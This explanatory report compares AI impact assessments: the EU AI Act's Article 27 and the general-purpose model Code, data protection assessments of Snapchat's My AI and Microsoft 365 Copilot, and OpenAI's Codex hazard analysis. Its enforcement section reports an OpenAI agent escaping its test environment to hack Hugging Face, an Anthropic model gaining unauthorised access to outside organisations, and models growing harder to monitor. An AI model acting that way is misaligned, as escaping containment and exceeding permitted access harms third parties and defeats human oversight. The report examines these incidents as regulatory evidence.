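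The provider continues to monitor the model after release. It might collect complaints, search public forums for signs of misuse or study records of how people use the model. If it learns that its model contributed to a serious incident, it has to report the incident by a deadline that depends on the harm. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

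The Code is also stricter about changes than Article 27, which gave the bank no clear duty to repeat its trial after the March update. If a provider's deliberate change to a model materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, the provider must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also generally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

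### Why uses still matter

A model-level assessment still has to consider how the model will be used, because the Code includes a principle of "contextual risk assessment". Although the chapter applies only to model providers, Samwald and colleagues want the assessment to include the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Testers must match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the tools it will have in a planned product. They must also consider products that already use similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. In its report, the provider describes how it expects people to use the model and explains its assumptions.

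Some researchers think that even assessing the whole model is the wrong starting point. In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model usually lacks the information that makes a use harmful. For example, a phishing email can look like any other message about a deadline, while the danger is in the linked page, which the model is never shown. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email filters.

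This is convincing for phishing, because the model does the same thing for an honest user and a fraudster. It is less convincing for rare and dangerous abilities. If a model cannot plan an attack on a power grid, it cannot do so for any user, so a good enough test can rule out that ability for every use. Oliver and colleagues relied on this when they allowed providers to stop testing once a simple but rigorous test has ruled out a given level of risk. A positive result is much less informative, since it does not show who will use the ability or how often. For a biological weapon that may not matter greatly, because one user could be enough.

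This argument for capability tests doesn't apply to discrimination, because even a weak model can discriminate, as COMPAS suggests. Bias is a tendency rather than an ability, and the harm depends on whom the model is used to assess and what they lose as a result. This is probably the best reason to assess discrimination differently from cyberattacks. But it doesn't justify providers leaving that assessment to their customers, which civil society groups feared would happen when the drafters changed the Code in early 2025.

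### The dispute over fundamental rights

The second draft of the Code, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, still included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that every provider had to assess. One of the draft's examples was a model that passes on illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems. This category could have covered ten banks that all refuse the same applicant because of a shared model.

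The third draft, of March 2025, removed discrimination from the compulsory list. It moved fundamental rights to a list of risks "for potential consideration", which also included child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A provider had to select a risk from this second list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Oliver and colleagues explained that they wanted to concentrate on such risks. They said that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other laws were better suited to them, including the AI Act's own rules on systems, data protection law and the rules for large online platforms.

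The European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, reviewed these laws in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and found gaps in all of them. Article 27 applies to few private companies. The platform rules require a risk assessment only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a company that only provides a model is not a platform. The general duty to manage the risks of high-risk systems covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. CDT concluded that a risk from the underlying model would fall outside this duty. That goes a little far, because a company that sells credit-scoring software can change its instructions to the model or how it uses the scores, even though it can't retrain somebody else's model.

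In *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to the Commission, the Ada Lovelace Institute, 5Rights Foundation and other groups objected more broadly that the draft let providers choose which risks to consider instead of requiring them to investigate. Outside evaluators would not help much, as they would assess only the risks that the provider had selected. Some defenders of the draft held that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished systems. The signatories replied that these risks also depend on how a provider trains and fine-tunes its model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle with the same engine.

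Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act also objected, in a letter that became public on 25 March 2025. *Civil society's urgent warning* reports their view that the risks of these models are significant by nature and need not be narrowed further by severity.

The text of the Act partly supports both sides. Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights, and CDT points out that recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, mentions bias and discrimination. But Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the critics do not fully explain what purpose this requirement serves if every serious risk from a powerful model meets it.

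The final Code is a compromise. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, which now mentions rights only briefly, under manipulation. However, Measure 2.1 requires every provider to look for risks of all five types, including risks to fundamental rights, and Samwald and colleagues name non-discrimination and privacy among the examples providers must draw on. They also added abilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. A provider must therefore consider discrimination and describe in its report how it did so, but it may conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and assess it no further. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will give much attention to risks that enter the assessment indirectly.

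### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read this condition. In one, "risk" means a whole category, such as discrimination or help with cyberattacks. Hardly any category is specific to the most advanced models, because older models can also discriminate and assist hackers. On this reading, even some of the Code's four specified risks might not count as systemic.

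Another possibility is to call a risk specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. In the hospital example, suppose that last year's models had already raised the gangs' success rate from 2% to 9%, and the new model raises it to 10%. The new model then adds half an attack a year to the 4.5 that would have happened anyway. This extra risk may be too small to count as systemic, although about five hospitals a year would be attacked with the help of AI.

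The third reading only requires the risk to come from abilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models have them too. Large-scale discrimination and hallucination could easily qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. Article 51 also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The AI Office likewise assumes in its guidelines that the capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models.

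They consider the definition a mistake. A model can lose its systemic-risk status once better models appear and it is no longer among the most advanced, even though the same customers still use it for the same things. They suggest defining systemic risk without reference to the frontier and deciding separately which providers should have to assess it. The law could then exempt small companies from the assessment without implying that their models are harmless. This seems sensible, and it would not necessarily add any providers to those with duties under Article 55.

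Some discrimination could count even on the second reading. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it. A bias that grows with capability is specific to advanced models in the sense this reading requires, but one that stays the same or shrinks is not.

### The bank's model from the provider's side

Suppose that the bank's supplier trained its own model with 3 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. It assesses the four specified risks, none of which involves loans. It also has to consider fundamental rights, and to do so it could test the model on 10,000 invented loan applications, changing only the applicant's name or country of birth. If the scores fall for people born abroad, the supplier has found a tendency that may appear in many customers' systems, without knowing who those customers are.

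The supplier could not predict from this test that the bank would wrongly refuse about 300 more people a year, because that figure also depends on the bank's instructions, its applicants and its cut-off score of 50. But if the supplier had warned the bank about the direction of the bias, the bank would have known what to look for. Such a test can still be useful when the supplier excludes credit scoring, because the Code's monitoring methods include collecting information about customers who break the rules of use.

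The supplier next asks whether the bias is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and compares it with the bias of the previous model. With the new model, reliable borrowers born abroad are 6 percentage points more likely to score below 50 than reliable borrowers born in the country. Suppose the gap was 12 points with the previous model. The supplier can truthfully report that the new model is less biased, and on the second reading it can probably leave discrimination out of the rest of the assessment.

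Now suppose that two banks of this size used the old model and 200 use the new one, and that each has 5,000 reliable applicants a year who were born abroad. The old model's bias harmed 2 × 5,000 × 12%, or 1,200 people a year. The new model's bias is half as large, but it harms 200 × 5,000 × 6%, or 60,000 people a year, which is fifty times as many. CDT had this kind of growth in mind when it argued that the Code should consider a model's reach as well as its new abilities.

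The bank and its supplier would produce very different documents:

| | Bank's assessment under Article 27 | Supplier's assessment under Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First use of a high-risk system by a deployer that Article 27 covers | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |
| Unit assessed | One organisation's use of one system | The model, including versions with few or no safeguards |
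| Who is affected | Loan applicants and others whom the bank can describe and often count | Large populations, mostly through scenarios |
| Evidence | The bank's records and trials, plus information from the provider | Capability tests, expert judgement, incident reports and monitoring |
| Timing | Before first use, with updates when the bank considers an entry out of date | From development onwards, in full before release, and again after important changes |
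| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |

The total of 60,000 refusals could easily appear in neither the banks' forms nor the supplier's report. Each bank would report its own 300 or so, and the supplier might report none. The 200 banks would send their forms to authorities in up to 27 countries, while the supplier's report would go to Brussels. Somebody could add up the numbers, but neither Article 27 nor the Code requires anyone to do so. The Code's second draft would have helped by requiring the supplier to assess discrimination across its customers before release, though the supplier would still have needed to find out roughly how many lenders used the model.

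The Code contains one other way to discover the problem. A supplier that learns its model has led to a breach of anti-discrimination law must report this within 15 days. But someone must first recognise the pattern, which a rejected applicant cannot do from her own letter alone.

Other harms go unassessed because the product is not high-risk. As CDT notes, a company can build a systemic-risk model into a product that the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover. Nobody then writes an Article 27 assessment. If the model's provider has also decided that the harm is not specific to advanced capabilities, a user of that product would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection or consumer law.

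### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. A company that sells a credit-scoring product could use the last of these channels if it discovers a bias in the underlying model.

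Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies.

By October the Commission was asking about particular incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents,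 which the AI Office judged insufficient.

Hugging Face was a victim of the agent and had never deployed it, so the company had no use to assess under Article 27. These incidents are therefore good evidence for assessing models as well as uses. It is less certain that the Act applies to these incidents, and lawyers dispute its reach, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which seems to include testing. But under the Act, only a model on the market has a provider, and a model still in testing may not be on the market yet.

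The Commission sent further questions in November, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These reports matter for the Code because it relies on monitoring to correct whatever a provider got wrong before release.

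The same month, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about a more basic problem. Uuk reports that they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. For now, a provider could understate a risk, and the AI Office might not find out until something went wrong.

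The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. None of these news reports mentions discrimination.

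## Data protection assessments of two general assistants: Snapchat's My AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot

The bank assessed one use of an assistant, and its supplier assessed the model behind it. A third option is to assess the finished product, which data protection law has already led organisations to do for general assistants. Two well-documented cases are My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. People can ask either of them about almost anything, but the assessors still identified specific risks, and both companies made changes as a result.

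### What Article 35 requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything that an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to process such data is the "controller". Under Article 35, a controller must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, with nearly the same Article 35. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the British data protection regulator, the assessment must contain:

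1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the people whose data the controller processes;
4. the measures it plans to take against those risks.

If the risk remains high despite the measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before it starts.

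The purpose of a general assistant is difficult to describe. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, eventually listed four purposes for My AI: a personalised experience, improving the service, advertisements that fit the conversation, and safety. Almost any company could write the same about its chatbot. The list doesn't distinguish a user looking for a Mexican restaurant from one asking how to tell his parents he is gay. Purposes this broad also make proportionality hard to judge, because an assistant that answers every question might need any fact about a user, whereas a calorie counter doesn't need data about religion.

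Article 35 of the GDPR is easier to apply to an assistant than Article 27 of the AI Act, because the assessment starts with how data is processed. An assessor can trace a message from a phone to each company's computers without knowing what the message is about. Article 35 also lets one assessment cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks, so Snap did not need a separate assessment for conversations about restaurants. The risks covered extend beyond privacy, since the ICO interprets "rights and freedoms" as including everything that the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

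### Four assessments in three months

Snap began to consider a chatbot in January 2023 and released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT technology. With each message, Snap sends OpenAI some of the user's earlier messages, whether the user is under 18, their city if they have shared a location, and Snap's rules for the answers.

The first assessment is dated 24 February, three days before the launch. Snap wrote a second version on 13 April and opened My AI to all its British users on 19 April. When the ICO asked to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO formally demanded every version on 19 May. Snap produced its third version that day and a fourth a week later.

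On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out what the regulator may order after hearing the company's side. The order would have stopped Snap from processing British users' data for My AI until it had an adequate assessment. The chatbot had several million users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Saker-Clark's *UK data watchdog issues Snapchat enforcement notice over AI chatbot* (2023) reported that John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, spoke of a "worrying failure".

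The notice provisionally found gaps in all four parts of the assessment. Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept each kind of data. It had not clearly described the "special category" data that users would share, such as ethnic origin or sexual orientation. It had compared My AI with a search engine without considering whether people tell a chatbot more. It had given one-word risk ratings without reasons.

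Snap's measures to reduce the risks were also weak. Snap wrote that every risk would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the first two versions of its assessment contained no extra measures for them. The first three versions relied on a warning inside the app not to share confidential information. Snap later moved this warning to a support page without explaining why in the assessment.

All four versions also recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted", which should have led Snap to consult the ICO. Snap said its staff had agreed on "medium" in meetings just before the launch, but someone had written down the wrong rating and nobody had noticed it in the later versions. The ICO accepted this explanation, supported by an executive's signed statement, but remarked on how often the error had survived a supposedly rigorous process. If the explanation is true, it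 suggests that nobody at Snap was using the document to make decisions.

Snap had information about its users. Between 1 March and 18 April 2023, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. In March, that age group made up only about 25.5% of the paying subscribers who used Snapchat daily, so teenagers were especially keen on the chatbot. Snap could have counted most of these users before it wrote the second version.

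### What the fifth version added

Snap sent the ICO a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the first launch. It describes step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft do with a message. For example, if a user seems to want to buy something, Microsoft receives the message, the answer, an identifier and some technical data, and supplies an advertisement. Microsoft's contract forbids it to build user profiles from this data. Snap keeps the technical data for 180 days, and written conversations until the user deletes them or for as long as the account exists.

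The fifth version lists seven risks:

- My AI may give biased, harmful or misleading answers.
- Users may share sensitive data, which would make any leak more harmful.
- Someone may access or use conversations without authorisation.
- Teenagers may share too much or rely too heavily on the answers, including for emotional support.
- Users without a paid subscription, who cannot remove My AI from the top of their chat list, may think that it processes their data even if they never use it.
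- A user's city, together with the conversation, may reveal who the user is and expose them to physical danger.
- My AI may process data about people who have never chosen to use it.

For each risk, Snap gave reasons for its ratings of likelihood and severity, explained how far its measures would help, and discussed measures it had rejected. It also went through the 15 principles of the ICO's code for children's online services, which led it to consider risks well beyond privacy. One risk was that teenagers would hand in My AI's answers as homework and never learn to do research, so Snap made the chatbot refuse to write essays. Parents can also see whether their child uses My AI, and Snap later let them switch it off. Snap's work shows that a data protection assessment can cover other rights, which, as Mantelero argues, such assessments tend to neglect.

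The ratings are less convincing. Snap rated the likelihood of showing teenagers unsuitable content as "probable" and the severity as "significant", which made the risk "high" before any measures to reduce it. It gave the risk from sensitive data the same two ratings but called it "medium". Perhaps "probable" referred to harm in the first case and only to users sharing such data in the second. The ICO did not comment on the difference.

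On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version, as of the date the ICO received it, complied with Article 35. It did not make a final ruling on the first four versions or examine whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News said the decision was therefore not an "unequivocal 'all clear'". In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told other companies to deal with data protection risks before they bring generative AI to market.

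The ICO also declined to endorse Snap's predictions. Snap expected people to be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine, although it listed oversharing by teenagers as a risk in the same document. Its log of problems with the chatbot's answers, from April to June 2023, already contained data on users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The ICO found it sufficient that Snap had considered how users would behave. This fits an earlier High Court judgment, which requires "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry". A company can therefore predict its users' behaviour wrongly and still have a lawful assessment.

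Snap could have written most of the fifth version of its assessment in February. It already knew where it sent the data, what its contracts allowed and that many of its users were teenagers, and it could easily have predicted that they would ask a chatbot to do their homework. The early versions are therefore mostly evidence that Snap was careless, and only weak evidence that data protection assessments cannot handle a general assistant.

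### Testing Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts texts, summarises meetings and answers questions. To do so, it can search an organisation's own files and emails, including files that staff have shared too widely by mistake. If a personnel officer once saved a list of salaries in a folder that everyone can open, a colleague who would never have looked there may now get the list in an answer.

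The consultancy Privacy Company assessed Copilot for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, schools and research institutes. SLM Rijk, the team that manages the Dutch central government's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, received a parallel assessment. The SURF assessment covered only the paid education licence that gives Copilot access to internal documents. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, the assessors left out risks to children because Microsoft does not offer this service to people under 18.

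They also tested Copilot on Windows, on a Mac and in a browser. They intercepted its network traffic and found 208 types of telemetry event, the small automatic reports that a program sends to its maker. In another test, they gave Copilot access to ten articles and asked it about international data transfers. PPC Land reports that it suggested five recent papers with different titles, but the source references for all five led to the same article, one of the original ten.

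The first assessment, from December 2024, ran to 213 pages and found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from the information security service for Dutch municipalities, sets out the four high risks in the government version:

- Users who ask what data Microsoft holds about their use of Copilot get incomplete and incomprehensible answers.
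- Copilot may generate false or incomplete information about people, and readers may not notice. The chat format encourages trust, and Microsoft did not share its measurements of accuracy.
- Microsoft does not document exactly which data it collects about use.
- Microsoft may keep these data for so long that somebody could work out whom they concern, even though a code replaces the name.

SURF advised its members not to use Copilot. It complained that Microsoft's information was "incomplete and incomprehensible", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). Amsterdam stopped its Copilot trial in February 2025 because of the government assessment, according to VNG's *Municipalities reconsider deployment of Microsoft Copilot* (2025). In a letter to SLM Rijk, Microsoft promised clearer documentation by 4 April 2025, along with a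 guide to help users read the data they receive.

Privacy Company's September 2025 update, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education*, found two medium and nine low risks. The medium risks were false or incomplete information about people, and how long Microsoft keeps usage data. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft could keep this data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days. The limit is now 18 months, which Privacy Company still considered excessive.

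The accuracy risk remained partly because of Microsoft's own safety measures. Copilot has a "Workplace Harms" filter meant to stop it from evaluating employees based on their messages. Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter, and universities could not adjust it or switch it off. A researcher who asks for a summary of interviews about bullying at work might get an incomplete one without learning why.

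SURF and SLM Rijk reassessed Copilot again in May 2026. Their advice did not change and the same two medium risks remain, according to a Microsoft manager's account, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026).

### Leaving the uses to each institution

SURF's "reference DPIA" of Copilot examines the general risks to the service's users, without predicting everything a university might do with it. Each institution remains the controller and has to assess the specific risks of its own use, as SURF's compliance team explains in a response to a European consultation (Gelpke, Brugman and Kornilova (2026), in *EDPB DPIA Template consultation*). The Dutch data protection authority has endorsed this approach, which saves every college from repeating the same technical work and lets SURF negotiate with Microsoft on behalf of the whole sector.

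The low ratings in the general assessment therefore hold only if an institution takes the measures that Privacy Company recommends, such as blocking the connection to Microsoft's search engine Bing. The institution also has to decide which tasks it can allow Copilot for, write a policy and check the quality of the results.

These decisions can matter more than anything in the reference DPIA. Suppose a press office and an appointments committee both use Copilot under the same licence and reference DPIA, and Copilot makes a serious mistake in 2% of its summaries about a named person. The press office only uses it to describe new buildings, so it will get no such mistakes. The committee uses it to summarise 500 applications, so it will get about ten bad summaries, and those ten applicants may miss out on a job as a result.

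Other public bodies have narrowed their assessments in different ways. *DPIA Copilot for Microsoft 365*, from the Danish state's IT agency, Statens It, defines three uses: general internal casework, an internal support chat, and help with cases that involve citizens. The ICO's draft assessment for its own staff (2024) covered only a trial with about 30 people, and the ICO planned to revise it before a wider release. The New Zealand Public Service Commission's *PSC M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) relies on an existing assessment of Microsoft's office software and examines only what Copilot changes. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) gives public bodies a template to adapt.

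The Danish approach comes closest to an ordinary use-specific assessment, and it works as long as employees keep to the three uses. A trial shows what people do with the assistant, though 30 employees of a data protection regulator are probably more careful than most users. The New Zealand approach saves work but can carry over mistakes from the older assessment.

The weak point is that the institution has to complete the assessment itself. Gelpke and colleagues note that many organisations struggle with the risk assessment in a DPIA, and that many have processing for which a DPIA is overdue. SURF has done the technical part, which a small college could hardly do for itself, but the college may not do the rest well either.

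### What the boundary of a product supplies

A finished product has known limits, even if its uses are open-ended. These limits gave the assessors three kinds of information that a model alone does not provide.

| | My AI | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Findings that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User group | Snapchat users, many of them aged 13 to 17 | Adults with a paid education licence | Extra risks to teenagers; no need to assess children for Copilot |
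| Interface | A chat with an "AI best friend" at the top of the chat list | A chat inside office programs, with a warning that answers may be wrong | Excessive reliance; confusion about who is using the chatbot; false information that looks reliable |
| Data flows | From Snap to OpenAI, and to Microsoft for advertising | From internal files and emails to the user; from the user's device to Microsoft | Use of conversations for advertising; exposure of badly protected files; excessive storage |

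OpenAI could not tell from the model alone whether a user would be a fourteen-year-old who wants a friend or a professor looking for a reference, or which company would store the conversation. The error with the five papers arose when Copilot matched its answer to a folder of documents, so it also depended on more than the model.

Reading the documents was enough to find that Snap's early assessments had no extra measures for teenagers and to work out how long Microsoft's terms might let it keep data. Finding the 208 types of telemetry event, the false references, and the sensitive data in Snap's log required a running product. Testers can find telemetry and false references before a launch, but it is much harder to test in advance what real users will confide to a chatbot, because people who know they are in a test may hold back.

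The cases also differ in who carried out the assessment. Snap assessed its own product, under pressure to launch, and produced a serious document only after the regulator had threatened to stop the service. SURF hired outsiders who published their findings, and it could advise a whole sector not to use the product. Microsoft still took months to respond, and two of the risks remain. But universities could read about the problems before deciding whether to adopt Copilot, whereas Snap's users had been chatting with My AI for months before its main risks were documented.

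SURF has also partly solved the problem of detecting errors that recur across institutions, which neither Article 27 nor the AI Act's code of practice solves. It asks every institution that uses Copilot to send it copies of all complaints about false personal data or wrong filtering. If ten universities each receive one complaint about the same kind of error, SURF can see the pattern. Ten banks using the same model have no one to collect their complaints in this way. SURF's system still depends on people noticing that Copilot has said something false about them, and an applicant usually won't know that Copilot's summary of them was wrong.

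### Harms outside the data

These cases suggest that impact assessments can work for general-purpose AI if the assessor examines a product instead of a model, but the best evidence against this comes from the Dutch government's own work on Copilot. Besides the DPIA, SLM Rijk started a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) of Copilot, which also covers rights other than privacy. The law did not require it, but the team wanted to gain experience with the method. *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), SLM Rijk's memo to government IT managers, reports that the team stopped the FRAIA because the method was less suitable for a general-purpose system. The team planned to look for additional methods and guidance first.

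Copilot had the same users, interface and data flows in both assessments, so a product boundary alone was not enough. The DPIA also had a narrower subject, personal data, which its assessors could follow through the system whatever people were using it for. Effects on freedom of expression and equal treatment can't be traced in the same way, because they depend on whether an official uses Copilot to tidy up a speech or to compare applicants for a benefit. This evidence is limited to one team and one method, and SLM Rijk described the stop as temporary.

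A DPIA also leaves out risks that don't involve personal data. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst narrowed the advice against using Copilot to the processing of personal data. It considered the risk low or absent when, for instance, a municipality has Copilot write a text about an event for residents. That is reasonable for a summer fair, but if the text tells residents where to go during a flood, a wrong street name could lead to deaths, even though the text contains no personal data. A DPIA would not cover a faulty formula in a hospital's budget for the same reason.

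My AI's assessment covers slightly more, because every conversation involves data about the user. Bad medical advice to a user therefore falls under misleading answers. The assessment also covers a classmate the user writes about, but not someone the user later harms with My AI's help, unless the conversation contains data about that person.

The ICO raised some wider harms with Snap, but only as part of the "context" that a DPIA should describe. In its preliminary notice, it criticised Snap for ignoring public concerns about generative AI, and cited an article on jobs and copyright and a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that language models could help cybercriminals. The fifth version of Snap's DPIA has a section on public concerns, but none of its seven risks is about lost jobs, copyright or cybercrime. These harms can affect people who usually don't appear in users'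 chats, such as illustrators who lose work to image generators.

How far Article 35 extends is disputed even for personal data. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities work together, has drafted a common DPIA template that covers the effects of accidental, unlawful and abnormal events as well as those of normal operation. Gelpke and colleagues object that Article 35 concerns risks from the processing itself and that unintended events belong in a security assessment. On their reading, a DPIA should still cover false information from Copilot, because Copilot produces it in normal use, but the risk of a criminal tricking Copilot into revealing somebody's emails belongs in the security assessment. The Board's template would cover both, but only as harm to the people whose data are involved.

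## Predicting uses before release: the hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex

SURF examined Microsoft 365 Copilot as a finished product and left each university to think about its own uses. A company that wants to know a new model's risks before release has to predict the uses itself. OpenAI tried this with Codex, a language model trained on public code from the website GitHub to write programs. Programmers could use Codex through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, and other companies could build it into their own products. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how they adapted safety engineering, the discipline used to make aircraft and power stations safe, to this model.

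The uses of Codex are easier to predict than those of a chat assistant because OpenAI meant it only to write code. But code can run a bakery's website or guide a missile, so the range of possible uses was still very wide.

### Measuring the model before looking for hazards

Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex's abilities first because, unlike an engineer assessing a lift, they did not already know roughly what the system could do and how it would fail. They admit that this order may seem counter-intuitive. They looked at how difficult a request Codex could follow, and found that it could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It could write standard code for building AI models, but it failed at programs that do several things at once and could not design a large system from a general description. The results are experts' descriptions rather than scores,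 and the experts needed considerable effort to interpret what Codex wrote.

The team then looked for hazards from six sources:

- applications, such as health, employment and safety-critical systems;
- alignment, meaning how far the model does what its user intends;
- the design of the system, including its interface and documentation;
- regulation and law;
- defence and security;
- economic and environmental effects.

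Of the sources on this list, only applications mainly require an assessor to predict uses. From the others, the team identified hazards that could arise in almost any use. Programmers might trust Codex so much that they stopped checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". Customers might copy licensed code without knowing it. Some programmers might lose their jobs, and the losses might fall mainly on the more diverse parts of the profession.

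For each hazard, the team estimated a severity from 1 to 4 and a likelihood from A to E, based on an American military standard. The two together determine what the company should do:

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| Critical (2) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
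| Major (3) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| Minor (4) | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the company must stop and fix the problem immediately. If a risk is "undesirable", senior managers decide whether to accept it.

The usual severity definitions did not cover everything a language model can do, so the team added manipulation, radicalisation, discrimination and errors with serious consequences. One of their examples is a model that secretly discriminates against loan or job applicants. OpenAI's assessors had thought of a use like the bank's by 2022, but they had little data for estimating likelihoods and relied on their capability tests.

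### From a programmer's mistake to a stranger's data

One of the hazards the team traced in full starts with a programmer who has made a small mistake in her code. She asks GitHub Copilot to continue, and Codex adds more defects like it. She accepts the suggestion, and her program now has a security hole. An attacker could use it to steal private data from the program's users, most of whom have probably never heard of Codex.

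Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, critical and probable, which counts as unacceptable. They proposed tools that scan code for security flaws, extra training to block harmful suggestions, and clearer documentation. With these measures they rated it 2C, which leaves the decision to senior managers. They wrote that it was still an open question how far each measure reduces a risk, so lowering the rating from 2B to 2C was a judgement.

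The team could trace this hazard without knowing what the program was for, because it can occur in any program. But its severity depends on the program, and the analysis gives it a single rating of 2B for all programs. A security hole in a hobbyist's chess game matters very little, while one in a hospital's records system could expose the data of thousands of patients.

Another hazard was that Codex would help a hostile group build weapons or aerospace systems. The team gave this a severity of 1 because it could kill people, but rated it improbable because Codex could only handle narrow, tightly specified tasks. Together, these ratings made the hazard acceptable after review. A one-step rise in likelihood would make it undesirable, and a two-step rise would make it unacceptable, so the result depended on Codex remaining this limited. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents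 could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and later models have gone far beyond that.

The proposed safeguards against this hazard included a limit on each customer's requests. The team expected the safeguards to change the rating from 1E to 3E, making the harm less severe but no less likely. It is hard to see how fewer requests would make a weapon less deadly. The change would also make no practical difference, since a hazard with either rating is acceptable after review.

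Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that developers of such models should always consider a set of safeguards, such as filters for harmful output and checks on who the customers are. They also wanted developers to keep evaluating their models after release, including in particular contexts of use. Their list was useful, but they did not regard it as complete, and they acknowledged that they couldn't yet predict everything models like Codex could do.

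### Giving the model an operating domain

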